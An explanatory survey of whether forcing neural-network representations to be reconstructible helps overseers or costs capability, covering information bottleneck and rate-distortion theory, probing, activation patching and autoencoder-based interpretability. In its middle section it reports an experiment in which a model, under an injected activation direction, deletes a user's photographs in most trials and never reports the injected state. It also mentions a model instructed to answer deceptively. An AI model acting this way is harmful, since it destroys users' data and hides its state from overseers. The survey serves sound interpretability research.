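# Does keeping representations reconstructible make AI models easier to oversee or less capable?

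## What it means for a representation to be reconstructible

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The numbers at a given layer are the network's representation of the input, also called its activations. Training adjusts the network's weights, the constants used to compute each layer, until the outputs score well on some task, and the representations take whatever form results. An overseer, the person or automated monitor judging what the network is doing, therefore has to interpret long lists of unlabeled numbers. One remedy is to require that a second program, a decoder, be able to rebuild something intelligible from them. This may make the network easier to inspect, but it may also force the network to keep detail its task doesn't need.

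Take a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Its early layers act as an encoder, a function f that maps a photograph x to a representation z. A small final stage g predicts the label y from z. The task loss is the penalty for predicting badly, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Now attach a decoder d that tries to redraw the photograph from z alone. The reconstruction loss measures how far the redrawn picture falls from the original, for instance by the squared difference averaged over all pixels. Training on both at once minimises

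total loss = task loss(g(z), y) + λ × reconstruction loss(d(z), x), where z = f(x).

The weight λ sets how much reconstructing the picture counts relative to predicting the label. At λ = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier. As λ rises, training rewards the encoder more for keeping the colour of the fur, the pattern of the sofa and the angle of the light. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the two losses as one method with different targets, where the decoder must output the label for prediction and the input for reconstruction. A network trained only to reproduce its input is an autoencoder. *Supervised autoencoders* (Le, Patterson and White, 2018) analyses networks trained on both a reconstruction loss and a task loss.

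Calling a representation "reconstructible" means little without specifying the decoder and the required accuracy. A thumbnail, for example, is enough to rebuild a photograph if blur is acceptable, but not if the fine details matter.

### Sufficient and minimal representations

Information theory gives a way to say how much a representation carries. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits. If cats and dogs are equally common, the label has an entropy of one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

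I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is zero when the variables are independent.

Suppose that photographs differ only in the animal (one of two), the setting (sofa or lawn) and the coat (four colours), with every combination equally likely. A photograph then has four bits of entropy, one of which is the label. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a representation Z sufficient for the task when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that Z keeps all the information the input X has about the label Y. Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement because a copy of the input satisfies it, as Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) point out in *To Compress or Not to Compress*. A sufficient representation is minimal when it has the smallest possible I(Z;X). In this example, the minimal representation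 holds one bit and the copy holds four.

The surplus consists of what Achille and Soatto call nuisances: anything that affects the input but has no mutual information with the label. They prove that for a nuisance N and a sufficient representation Z,

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The copy can therefore hold up to three bits about setting and coat, while the minimal representation holds none. They also show that the information held about some nuisance comes within H(Y|X) of the bound, and H(Y|X) is zero when the photograph determines the label. So a sufficient representation holds as little information about nuisances as possible if and only if it is minimal. No decoder, however powerful, can recover from a task-minimal representation whether the cat sat on a sofa, and an encoder whose output must allow the photograph to be redrawn accurately cannot be task-minimal.

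What counts as a nuisance depends on the data as well as the task. If people mostly photograph cats indoors, a sofa in the picture carries information about the label, and a classifier may come to rely on it, which an overseer would want to catch. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) describes a tradeoff for designers, in which strong reconstruction objectives preserve fine detail but limit abstraction, while weaker ones risk discarding information that would have helped with interpretation or prediction. The information bottleneck formula sets an explicit penalty for each extra bit the representation keeps.

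Mutual information doesn't depend on the format of a representation. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) notes that it stays the same under any invertible transformation, so a thoroughly but reversibly scrambled photograph has as much of it as a clear one. The usable information, which is the amount a decoder of limited power can extract, may be far less than the total.

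### Four things a decoder may have to rebuild

Recovering the photograph is only one of several requirements that researchers call "reconstruction" or something similar. For the model's capability, the important difference between these requirements is what gets trained. Training a separate decoder on a frozen model leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The model can get worse at its task only if training changes its own weights.

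In the combined objective above, the loss for reconstructing the input from the representation helps set the encoder's weights, so it changes the classifier. A decoder fitted afterwards, with the encoder frozen, would read the representation without changing it. *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* covers both cases. It first examines how much of an image the activations of already trained classifiers preserve, and then trains the classifiers together with new decoding pathways.

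Many language models work through a problem in words before they answer. Some newer ones instead feed their last internal vector back in as the next input at each step. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a single model on the sum of two losses. One scores the final answer, and the other scores how well the same model can write out the reference reasoning steps from the hidden vectors without seeing the question. Withholding the question matters because a decoder that could see it might solve the problem afresh and produce sensible reasoning that didn't come from the vectors. Both losses change the weights of the model that does the reasoning. Heima, an earlier system, used separate decoders to translate the vectors into text.

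The representation being rebuilt can be an activation, recovered from a sparse code or a written explanation. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation h as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Its training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the size of the code, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖c‖₁, where c is the code and ĥ the rebuilt activation. A natural language autoencoder uses prose instead of a code. In the version described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, one language model (the verbalizer) writes a description of an activation, and another (the reconstructor) computes an activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation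 is close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery. The verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but that model's own weights stay fixed. Sparse codes and written explanations therefore don't affect the model's capabilities unless someone runs it with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones.

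One form of reconstruction uses probes to recover only chosen facts. A probe is a small predictor, often linear, that researchers fit to a network's activations to read off one property, such as whether there was a sofa in the photograph. A fact is decodable if a freshly fitted probe can read it. Ordinary probing does not change the model, but Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trains linear predictors together with a language model so that certain facts picked in advance, the designated content, stay decodable. The objective is the language-modelling loss plus w times the predictors' loss, which has the same form as the cat-and-dog objective, with a short list of facts in place of the photograph. A predictor that trains alongside the model could adapt to its quirks, so Dingeto judges decodability only by new, independently fitted probes.

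### Held, used and truly reported

An overseer might use a working decoder to learn what information the model holds, what information the model uses, or whether a report about the model's state is true. Good evidence on one of these questions can be useless for answering another.

Probes test most directly what information a model holds. *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes that a successful probe is good evidence that the information is present, but a failed one is poor evidence that it is absent, because a different probe might have succeeded. Even when information is present, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

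To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another and check whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tried this on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, which they had trained to count black squares and rectangles. In the final layers, linear probes could read the total count from patches containing an object with more than 90 percent accuracy. But copying the activation of such a patch from an image with two objects into the run for an image with one did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same kind of patch, yet copying its activation changed the answer from one to two. An overseer relying only on probe accuracy would therefore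 have examined the final layers instead of the middle ones.

Those were synthetic images and a small network, but the pattern also appears in large language models. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 27B how confident it was in its answers to trivia questions. When they pushed the activation at the line break after the answer towards high or low confidence, the model's stated confidence shifted the same way. The same push one position later had no effect, even though a probe could also read the confidence there.

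A probe can also track the right property through features that have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in a model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then ranked the features once by their alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Removing shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When the features were ranked on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between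 shared and probe-only features shrank to 12 against 8.5 percent. The probe-only features therefore do affect the answer, but less than the shared ones.

A model may fail to report information that a probe can read from its activations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a "pain direction" to the activations of open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what, if anything, had changed. The direction is a pattern that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. Its label does not establish that the model feels pain. A linear probe distinguished the pain condition from sadness with 98 to 100 percent accuracy, so the activations contained the information. The direction also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs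 in 80 to 83 percent of trials under the pain direction and in 16 to 29 percent under sadness. Yet in the main reporting experiment, the same model named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. After a little extra training, the smaller models learned to report it on every held-out task, which suggests that the information had been available to report before the training. Ferrara injected this state artificially, and states that arise during a model's ordinary work may behave differently.

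An explanation written by a separate reader can also have the opposite fault and assert something the model does not represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizer, given the activation from a text about a historical dynasty, might name a king the text never mentions. They call such claims confabulations. The training objective does not require the prose to mean what it appears to mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore argues that a reconstruction score cannot establish whether the text describes the state accurately.

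### Three questions to test

Whether reconstructible representations make AI models easier to oversee or less capable is really several questions, which experiments can only address separately. To test fairly whether requiring reconstructibility helps an overseer, researchers must give the overseer something to find out and check the finding against an independent method. They must also specify whether the finding concerns what the model holds, what it uses, or the truth of a report. A high reconstruction score alone does not show that the requirement helps an overseer.

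Requiring a representation to be reconstructible can also make it keep information the task doesn't need. If a decoder must redraw a picture of a cat on a sofa, the representation has to encode the sofa as well as the cat. A code labelled "cat" may also carry information about the lighting that later layers use. The test is whether the representation contains information beyond what the task or the code's label accounts for.

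To find out whether requiring reconstructible representations makes models less capable, researchers need to compare models trained with and without the requirement, using equal data and compute. The requirement need not make them less capable. Le and colleagues studied reconstruction as a regularizer, an addition to training meant to improve performance on new examples, and *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks* reports better image classification after joint training. Given a picture of a cat on a sofa, an encoder with spare capacity may keep the details of the sofa without losing any of the cat, while an encoder without it has to leave something out.

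## How many bits a task needs and how many reconstruction needs

Whether an encoder has room for both the cat and the sofa depends on how many bits each takes. Information theory gives the minimum number of bits that any network needs for the task, for reconstruction, and for both together. Yang, Mandt and Theis (2023), in *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression*, explain that no code can rebuild a source perfectly with fewer bits on average than its entropy, and that the best code comes within one bit of it. The entropy is four bits for the toy photographs and one bit for their labels.

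### The least rate for a given error

Most decoders may make some errors. Choose a distortion d(x, x̂), which scores how far a rebuilt x̂ falls from the original x, and a limit D on its average. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion function is the smallest rate that stays within the limit:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all encodings whose average d(X,X̂) is at most D.

The rate falls as the limit loosens. Engineers can approach R(D) by coding long runs of inputs together, while a network that encodes one input at a time usually needs somewhat more, so R(D) is best read as a floor. For a quantity with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution of variance σ², and with squared error as the distortion,

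R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) when D is below σ², and 0 otherwise.

No bits are needed at D = σ² because always guessing the mean achieves that error. Each bit added divides the error by four.

The function depends on the choice of the distortion measure d. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that rate-distortion theory doesn't help with this choice, so choosing d arbitrarily means selecting features arbitrarily. In their example of speech, a transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave and preserves the words but loses the voice. That loss counts as distortion if d is computed on the sound wave, but not if it is computed on the words.

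### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues replaced the hand-picked distortion with a second variable, Y, that defines what is relevant. It might be the transcript of a recording or the label of a photograph. They look for the representation Z, computed from X alone, that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the rate, which penalizes every bit that Z keeps about the input. The second term rewards information about the label, and β sets how many bits of rate one bit of label information is worth. At β = 0, the best representation is a constant. If the sofa is unrelated to the label, a bit about it adds one to the first term and nothing to the second.

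The bottleneck is itself a rate-distortion problem, with lost predictive information as the distortion. Because the encoder computes Z from X alone, the information that X has about Y splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

The last term is what the photograph would still reveal about the label to someone who already had Z. Solving for I(Z;Y) and substituting turns the objective into

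I(X;Z) + β I(X;Y|Z) − β I(X;Y).

The final term depends only on the data, so the encoder cannot change it. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) point out in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that the rest is a rate plus β times a distortion.

For a single input, this distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|z), which measures how much worse predictions of the label become when they are based on z instead of x. Tishby and colleagues derived it from the objective rather than assuming it. If a photograph and its representation both imply a 90 percent chance of a cat, the distortion is zero, however little of the picture the representation keeps. Unlike squared error, this measure is not fixed in advance, because p(y|z) depends on which inputs the encoder maps to the same z.

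### Meeting both limits with one code

Suppose now that the same code must support both the prediction and the reconstruction. Liu, Zhang and Poor (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Characterizing Semantic Information*, defined the rate this requires. In the notation used here, a decoder produces an estimate Ŷ of the label and a rebuilt input X̂, with average errors of at most D_task and D_rec:

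R(D_task, D_rec) = min I(X; Ŷ, X̂), subject to both limits.

This joint rate is never below either single rate, because any code that meets both limits also meets each one separately, and each single rate is the lowest that meets its limit. The joint rate is at most the sum of the two single rates, because an encoder can always send the two separate codes one after the other.

Where the joint rate falls between those bounds depends on how much the requirements overlap. Liu and colleagues show that the overlap is complete when the target and the input are both single Gaussian numbers. An estimate of one is then a rescaled estimate of the other, so the joint rate equals the larger of the two single rates. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (Furutanpey and Bunte, 2026) gives a case of partial overlap. Suppose a whole number from 0 to 5 is chosen at random, with each equally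 likely, and the task is to report whether it is at least 2 and whether it is at least 3. The first answer alone takes 0.918 bits and the second takes 1 bit, but the pair takes only 1.459 bits because a yes to the second question implies a yes to the first.

At a fixed rate, a smaller error on the hidden state that the task concerns implies a larger error on the observation, and vice versa. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) derives this tradeoff as a corollary of the joint formula. *Semantic Compression with Side Information* (2022) shows numerically that recovering only the task variable can take a lower rate than recovering the source. Its examples include an integer source where the task is to tell odd from even.

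These rates also apply to the inner layers of a network. Harell, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Rate-Distortion Theory in Coding for Machines and its Applications* that, under mild conditions, an ideal code for an intermediate layer needs the same rate as an ideal code for the input, for the same tolerated error in the network's output. Furutanpey and Bunte show that this equality can fail once there is a second task. Suppose a layer records only whether the number in their example lies in 0–1, 2–3 or 4–5. This is enough to answer the first question perfectly, but it doesn't distinguish 2 from 3, so no code built on that layer, whatever its rate, is enough to answer the second without error.

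### Ten coin flips

For example, an input might consist of ten independent fair coin flips. The first is the answer to the task, the second is a fact the overseer cares about, and the other eight are noise. A representation needs 1 bit to keep the answer and 2 bits to keep both the answer and the overseer's fact. Reconstructing the input exactly takes 10 bits, 8 of which encode noise.

Now suppose the encoder has room for 4 bits and is trained to minimise the number of flips the decoder gets wrong. If the encoder copies any four flips, the decoder has to guess the other six and gets three of them wrong on average. The loss is the same whichever four the encoder copies. If a task loss reserves one bit for the answer, three bits remain for the other nine flips, and only a third of the possible selections include the overseer's flip.

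Coding many inputs together can spread the errors evenly across the nine flips, instead of copying some flips and dropping others. The three remaining bits per input could then reproduce each flip correctly about 83 percent of the time, but the overseer's flip would be no more accurate than the noise. If the objective specifies the overseer's flip, that flip is reproduced correctly every time and two of the four bits are left unused.

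### Two quantities of different size

Coin flips all have the same variance, but when parts of an input differ in variance, squared error favours the parts that vary most, which may not be the parts the task needs. Suppose the input consists of two independent Gaussian quantities, one with variance 16 and one with variance 1, and the task depends only on the smaller one. In a photograph, the larger quantity might be the overall brightness and the smaller one a faint marking that separates two breeds.

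To minimise the total squared error at a given rate, the encoder should give each fraction of a bit to whichever quantity currently has the larger error. Information theorists call this rule reverse water-filling. The large quantity starts with an error of 16 and the small one with an error of 1, so the encoder gives its first 2 bits to the large one, reducing its error to 16/4² = 1. It then divides any further bits equally between the two.

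| Total rate (bits) | Bits on the large quantity | Bits on the small quantity | Error on the large | Error on the small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

At 2 bits, the code has removed 15 of the original 17 units of squared error but holds no information about the task. If the task tolerates a squared error of 1/4 on the small quantity, a code for the task alone needs ½ log₂(1/¼) = 1 bit. A code that minimises the total squared error of both quantities needs 4 bits to reach the same accuracy on the small one.

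Stating the task limit explicitly avoids most of those extra bits. Suppose the error on the small quantity must be at most 1/4 and the total error at most 2. The most compact code uses 1 bit for the small quantity and ½ log₂(16/1.75) ≈ 1.6 bits for the large one, which can then have an error of 1.75. The total is about 2.6 bits, more than the 2 bits needed for reconstruction alone but less than the 3 bits needed for separate task and reconstruction codes. Liu and colleagues solve a more general problem of this sort, with a Gaussian target and several noisy measurements of it. They find that for some combinations of limits, encoding the measurements without regard to the target increases the error on the target.

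The order in which the encoder allocates its bits depends on the units of measurement. If the small quantity is measured in units ten times finer, its variance becomes 100, so the encoder gives it the first bits. The mutual information stays the same, but squared error now penalizes mistakes in that quantity more heavily. A designer who knows which small quantity is important can therefore protect it by giving its error more weight.

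### Preparing for a range of tasks

An overseer usually cannot list every question in advance, but may know which differences between inputs will never matter. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) derives how many bits a representation needs in that situation. The paper considers every task whose answer stays the same under a chosen set of transformations, such as shifting or brightening a picture. Inputs that these transformations turn into one another form a class, and a function M(X), the maximal invariant, gives each class its own value. Predicting M(X) is the hardest of these tasks, so a representation that predicts it correctly supports all the others.

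Suppose every task may lose up to δ bits of prediction quality, which Dubois and colleagues measure by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For discrete inputs, and for δ smaller than H(M(X)), the least rate is

Rate(δ) = H(M(X)) − δ = H(X) − H(X|M(X)) − δ.

Storing X exactly takes H(X) bits. Discarding the details that the transformations change reduces this by H(X|M(X)) bits without worsening the best possible prediction. One example is a series of coin flips for tasks that ignore their order, where the number of heads is enough. For ten fair flips, that number has an entropy of 2.7 bits, compared with 10 for the full series. But if an overseer asks about the second flip, the number of heads isn't enough to answer, because the question depends on order.

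To build a practical compressor, Dubois and colleagues started with CLIP, a network already trained on 400 million images to match each image with its caption. This training in effect treats an image and its caption as equivalent and discards what a caption would leave out. They froze CLIP and trained a compression stage on its output, using a separate collection of photographs. They then tested the compressor on eight classification datasets not used to train it, fitting a small new classifier for each.

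On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the code used about 1,350 bits per image. JPEG, at the quality ImageNet uses for storage, used 1.49 million, or 1,104 times as many. The new classifier labelled 76.3 percent of test images correctly, compared with 76.1 percent for a strong network trained on the uncompressed images.

The size of the saving depends heavily on the comparison with JPEG, which aims to preserve how a picture looks. JPEG files vary with the size of the picture, whereas the new code stayed between about 1,200 and 1,500 bits on every dataset. On the seven datasets other than ImageNet, the saving ranged from 7-fold to 150-fold. Replacing the ImageNet pictures with CLIP features reduced their size about 98-fold, to 15,200 bits, and the added compression reduced it another 11-fold. The compression usually had little effect on accuracy, but on a dataset of tissue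 slides it lowered accuracy from 84.5 to 80.9 percent. The experiment shows that these classification tasks need little of the information in a picture, but it does not test whether a network classifies worse when training also requires it to reconstruct the picture.

A smaller experiment in the same work comes closer to answering that question. It used STL10, a dataset of photographs. One compressor learned to recognise which images were altered versions of the same picture, and it used 121 times fewer bits than lossless storage with no loss of accuracy. Another learned to redraw the unaltered picture. It used 175 times fewer bits, but accuracy fell by 16 percentage points even when the classifier worked directly from the compressed code. Dubois and colleagues attribute the drop to the network they used as the encoder, and the two compressors also used different numbers of bits, so the result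 is weak evidence against reconstruction as such.

They also warn that the discarded information cannot be recovered. A code built around captions may make it impossible to outline the objects in a picture later, so they suggest keeping an original copy in case the tasks change. A stored copy would show an overseer what the network received, but not what its representation kept.

Requiring a code to answer one more specific question can add far fewer bits than requiring reconstruction. Furutanpey and Bunte compressed an early layer of an ImageNet classifier, training one code to preserve 30 broad categories and another to preserve 240 finer ones as well. The rates were 0.198 and 0.267 bits per pixel, a rise of about 35 percent. Only the second code met their limits on accuracy loss of three percentage points for broad categories and five for fine ones. The first exceeded even the broad limit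 on the test images, so the 35 percent doesn't measure the extra bits needed at equal broad accuracy.

Furutanpey and Bunte conclude that the required rate depends on which questions must be answerable from the code, not on whether a human or a machine asks them. A person checking one decision may need fewer bits than a program with many tasks. They add that preserving the information needed for a listed set of tasks does not, in general, guarantee anything for inspections that nobody specified. The 2026 survey *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* still describes choosing what to preserve for unknown later tasks as a key challenge.

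### When the extra bits cost nothing

Let C be the number of bits a layer can carry. If C is at least the joint rate, some encoder meets both limits, so reconstruction need not use capacity the task needs. If C is between the task's own rate and the joint rate, the layer can meet the task limit but not both, and the weights in the training loss determine which error grows. With ten coin flips and exact reconstruction, the two goals conflict in a layer that can carry 1 to 9 bits but not in one that can carry 10.

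Reconstruction and prediction need not conflict, which is easiest to see when the input determines the label, as it does in many classification problems. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, plot the most information a representation can have about the label against its rate, which is the information it has about the input. The curve rises by one bit for each bit of rate until it reaches H(Y), the entropy of the label, and then stays flat. Beyond that point, a representation can hold any amount of extra information about the input and predict the label equally well.

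In one experiment, a network recognised handwritten digits through a layer of two noisy units. Identifying one of ten roughly equally common digits takes about 2.3 nats of information. When training did not penalise the layer for keeping information about the image, it kept about 8 nats and still predicted the training labels almost perfectly. Even this narrow layer therefore kept several nats more than the task needed. Whether large networks keep such a surplus when nothing requires it is a separate empirical question.

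The same curve makes the bottleneck objective degenerate. On its rising part, the rate and the label information have the same value r, so the objective I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y) equals (1 − β)r. For β above 1, this is minimized at the corner of the curve, where r = H(Y). For β below 1, it is minimized at r = 0, where the representation holds no information about the input. At β = 1, every point on the rising part is equally good. Gradually raising β therefore makes the optimal representation jump from empty to task-minimal as β passes 1.

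For oversight, this means that at every finite β above 1, the optimal representation keeps the whole label and none of the surplus, not even a little of the sofa. In the digit experiment, the surplus disappeared as soon as there was any penalty on the rate. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that much the same happens when the input almost determines the label, because the optima then lie close to the corner.

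The proposed remedy is to square the rate, r = I(X;Z). Minimising I(X;Z)² − β I(Z;Y) gives r = β/2 until r reaches H(Y), so for a one-bit label, β = 1 selects half a bit. This restores control over how much label information the representation keeps, but it still doesn't reward keeping information beyond the label. A representation can also score optimally without being informative in any useful sense. For example, one optimal half-bit code copies the label half the time and outputs a blank otherwise.

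### When they displace task information

The number of units in a layer limits the information it can carry only if noise or rounding limits each unit's precision. Without either, a single real number could encode an entire photograph in its digits. A unit whose signal has variance S, with added Gaussian noise of variance N, carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. At S/N = 15 that is 2 bits per unit, so two such units could carry the 4 bits allowed in the coin-flip example.

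Image compression directly shows the effects of a binding limit on bits because designers set the limit. *You've Seen Enough* (Pham-Dinh, Nami and colleagues, 2026) compresses street scenes for a frozen network that labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Ordinary joint training minimises the bit rate plus weighted penalties for poor reconstruction and poor labelling, so a sharper picture always lowers the loss. The paper's method instead sets a target picture quality and penalises the encoder for exceeding it. It needed 22.8 percent fewer bits than ordinary joint training at the same labelling accuracy.

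The gain was largest at low and middle bitrates, which is consistent with reconstruction and labelling competing for bits. In one scene at about 0.03 bits per pixel, letting picture quality fall from 36.5 to 31.1 decibels raised the labelling score from 33.2 to 42.4 percent. Bits moved from road and sky to vehicles, poles and the edges of objects. That scene is a selected example. The 22.8 percent saving comes from a schedule that used lower quality targets at lower bitrates. With one fixed target at all bitrates, the saving ranged from 3 to 22.5 percent.

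Putting more weight on classification can also make reconstruction worse. In experiments on handwritten digits at a fixed rate, *A Theory of Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression* (2025) found that reconstructions became blurrier as that weight increased. Some of this conflict can arise in the decoder. *Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that for a Gaussian source, a single encoder can reach every point of the tradeoff between squared error and classification, with a different decoder for each point.

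Designers can also store the two kinds of information separately. Choi and Bajić's codec, in *Scalable Image Coding for Humans and Machines* (2021), reads object detections from one part of the compressed file without rebuilding the picture. The remaining parts are used for further tasks and human viewing. *Base Layer Efficiency in Scalable Human-Machine Coding* (2023) made the task part of such a codec more efficient, which saved bits on several tasks but made reconstruction somewhat worse at a given bit rate. Separate storage lets a system perform the task without reading the extra bits, but if the total number of bits is fixed, giving more to one part leaves fewer for the other.

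A shortage of training data can also be a constraint. Tishby and Zaslavsky use a known bound on how far the label information measured on n training examples can exceed the true value. The bound grows in proportion to K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels and K is the effective number of distinct representations, roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z). Each surplus bit doubles K, so keeping the bound the same requires four times as many examples. The three surplus bits about setting and coat in the toy photographs would require 64 times as many. Because the bound is a worst-case guarantee, actual performance may deteriorate far less, or even improve if reconstruction works as a regularizer.

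Neither R(D) nor the bottleneck objective accounts for computation. A reconstruction loss takes up part of what a network of fixed size can learn in a fixed number of training steps, even if the layer has more bits than it needs. A layer can also hold information in a form that is hard for later layers to use. Dubois and colleagues raise this risk for their own compressed codes, although their experiments did not show it. Enough capacity in bits is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reconstruction to leave capability unharmed.

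## What trained networks keep of their input

If ordinary training already leaves the input recoverable, a reconstruction loss is unnecessary. Kolchinsky and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained without a penalty on surplus information kept several nats more information about its input than the task required, but the layer they measured had only two units. In larger networks, the layers of image classifiers lose much of what they receive, while a 2025 theorem implies that language models lose nothing of their prompts. These results are compatible because they concern decoders of very different power.

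### The dispute over compression

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby argued, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, that networks discard input information they don't need for the task, without being trained explicitly to do so. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 bits into two classes. Each unit applied the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell in. The layers' information about the label rose during a short fitting phase, and their information about the input then fell during a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of training on small batches of examples, and believed that compression largely explained why deep networks avoid overfitting.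 On that view, a reconstruction loss would work against the process that lets networks generalise.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The compression phase disappeared. They traced the difference to the bins, which are part of the measurement and not of the network, using a single unit that computes tanh(wx) from a normally distributed input x. As w grows from zero, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. Once w is large, almost all outputs are close to −1 or 1 and fall in the two end bins, so the measured information drops to about one bit. But tanh is invertible, so the exact output determines x at every nonzero w, and the true mutual information remains infinite.

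Saxe and colleagues also found comparable compression when they trained on all the examples at once, which removes the batch randomness, and they found networks that generalised without compressing. Their results did support one kind of compression. When only some of the input dimensions mattered to the task, information about the others fell while the network was fitting the data, rather than in a separate phase afterwards, even though total information about the input rose.

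Later work did not settle whether compression is general. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, cite a review in which six studies observed a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, consider many earlier measurements unreliable. They trained 375 networks whose measured layers output only zeros and ones, so the information is finite and equals the entropy of the layer's pattern. Even then, an estimate from N samples cannot exceed log₂ N bits, and 10,000 test images suffice only for layers of up to about ten units.

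Within those limits, in a large majority of the experiments, a layer finished training with at least 25 percent less information about the input than it had at its peak. One ten-unit layer in a digit classifier ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that it had collapsed to roughly one pattern per digit. The network was 96.8 percent accurate, so training had brought this layer close to keeping only the information the task required, although nothing penalised it for keeping more.

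However, compression did not reliably go with better performance across datasets and architectures, where the rank correlation between the information a layer kept and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information either by shedding irrelevant detail or by becoming uninformative about the task, and a fall in total information does not distinguish the two. Networks can also perform well without losing information about their input. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, notes that networks designed to be invertible keep the same information about the input in every layer and still matched the best results on standard benchmarks.

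### How much each layer lets through

An overseer cares less about the total number of bits than about what a decoder can rebuild. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters across its input. At each position it reads a small patch and outputs one number per filter. For every layer, the researchers took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to rebuild the patch from the layer's output. They then scored the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Recoverability is the fraction of variance explained,

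R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches).

Among layers whose filters span more than one pixel, recoverability fell from about 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end in seven of the nine networks. The other two, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, were designed for efficiency. In MobileNetV2, recoverability fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

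Each score describes a single layer. The patch is the layer's own input, which earlier layers have already transformed, so a score of 0.3 in the last layer does not mean that 30 percent of the photograph survives. A high score can simply mean that little information was left in the layer's input. When Spiridonov and colleagues trained the VGG16 network on a dataset with ten labels, the last layer scored 0.98, compared with 0.75 for a similar dataset with a hundred labels. Layers with random weights showed almost the same average gap between the two datasets, so the gap came from the layers' inputs.

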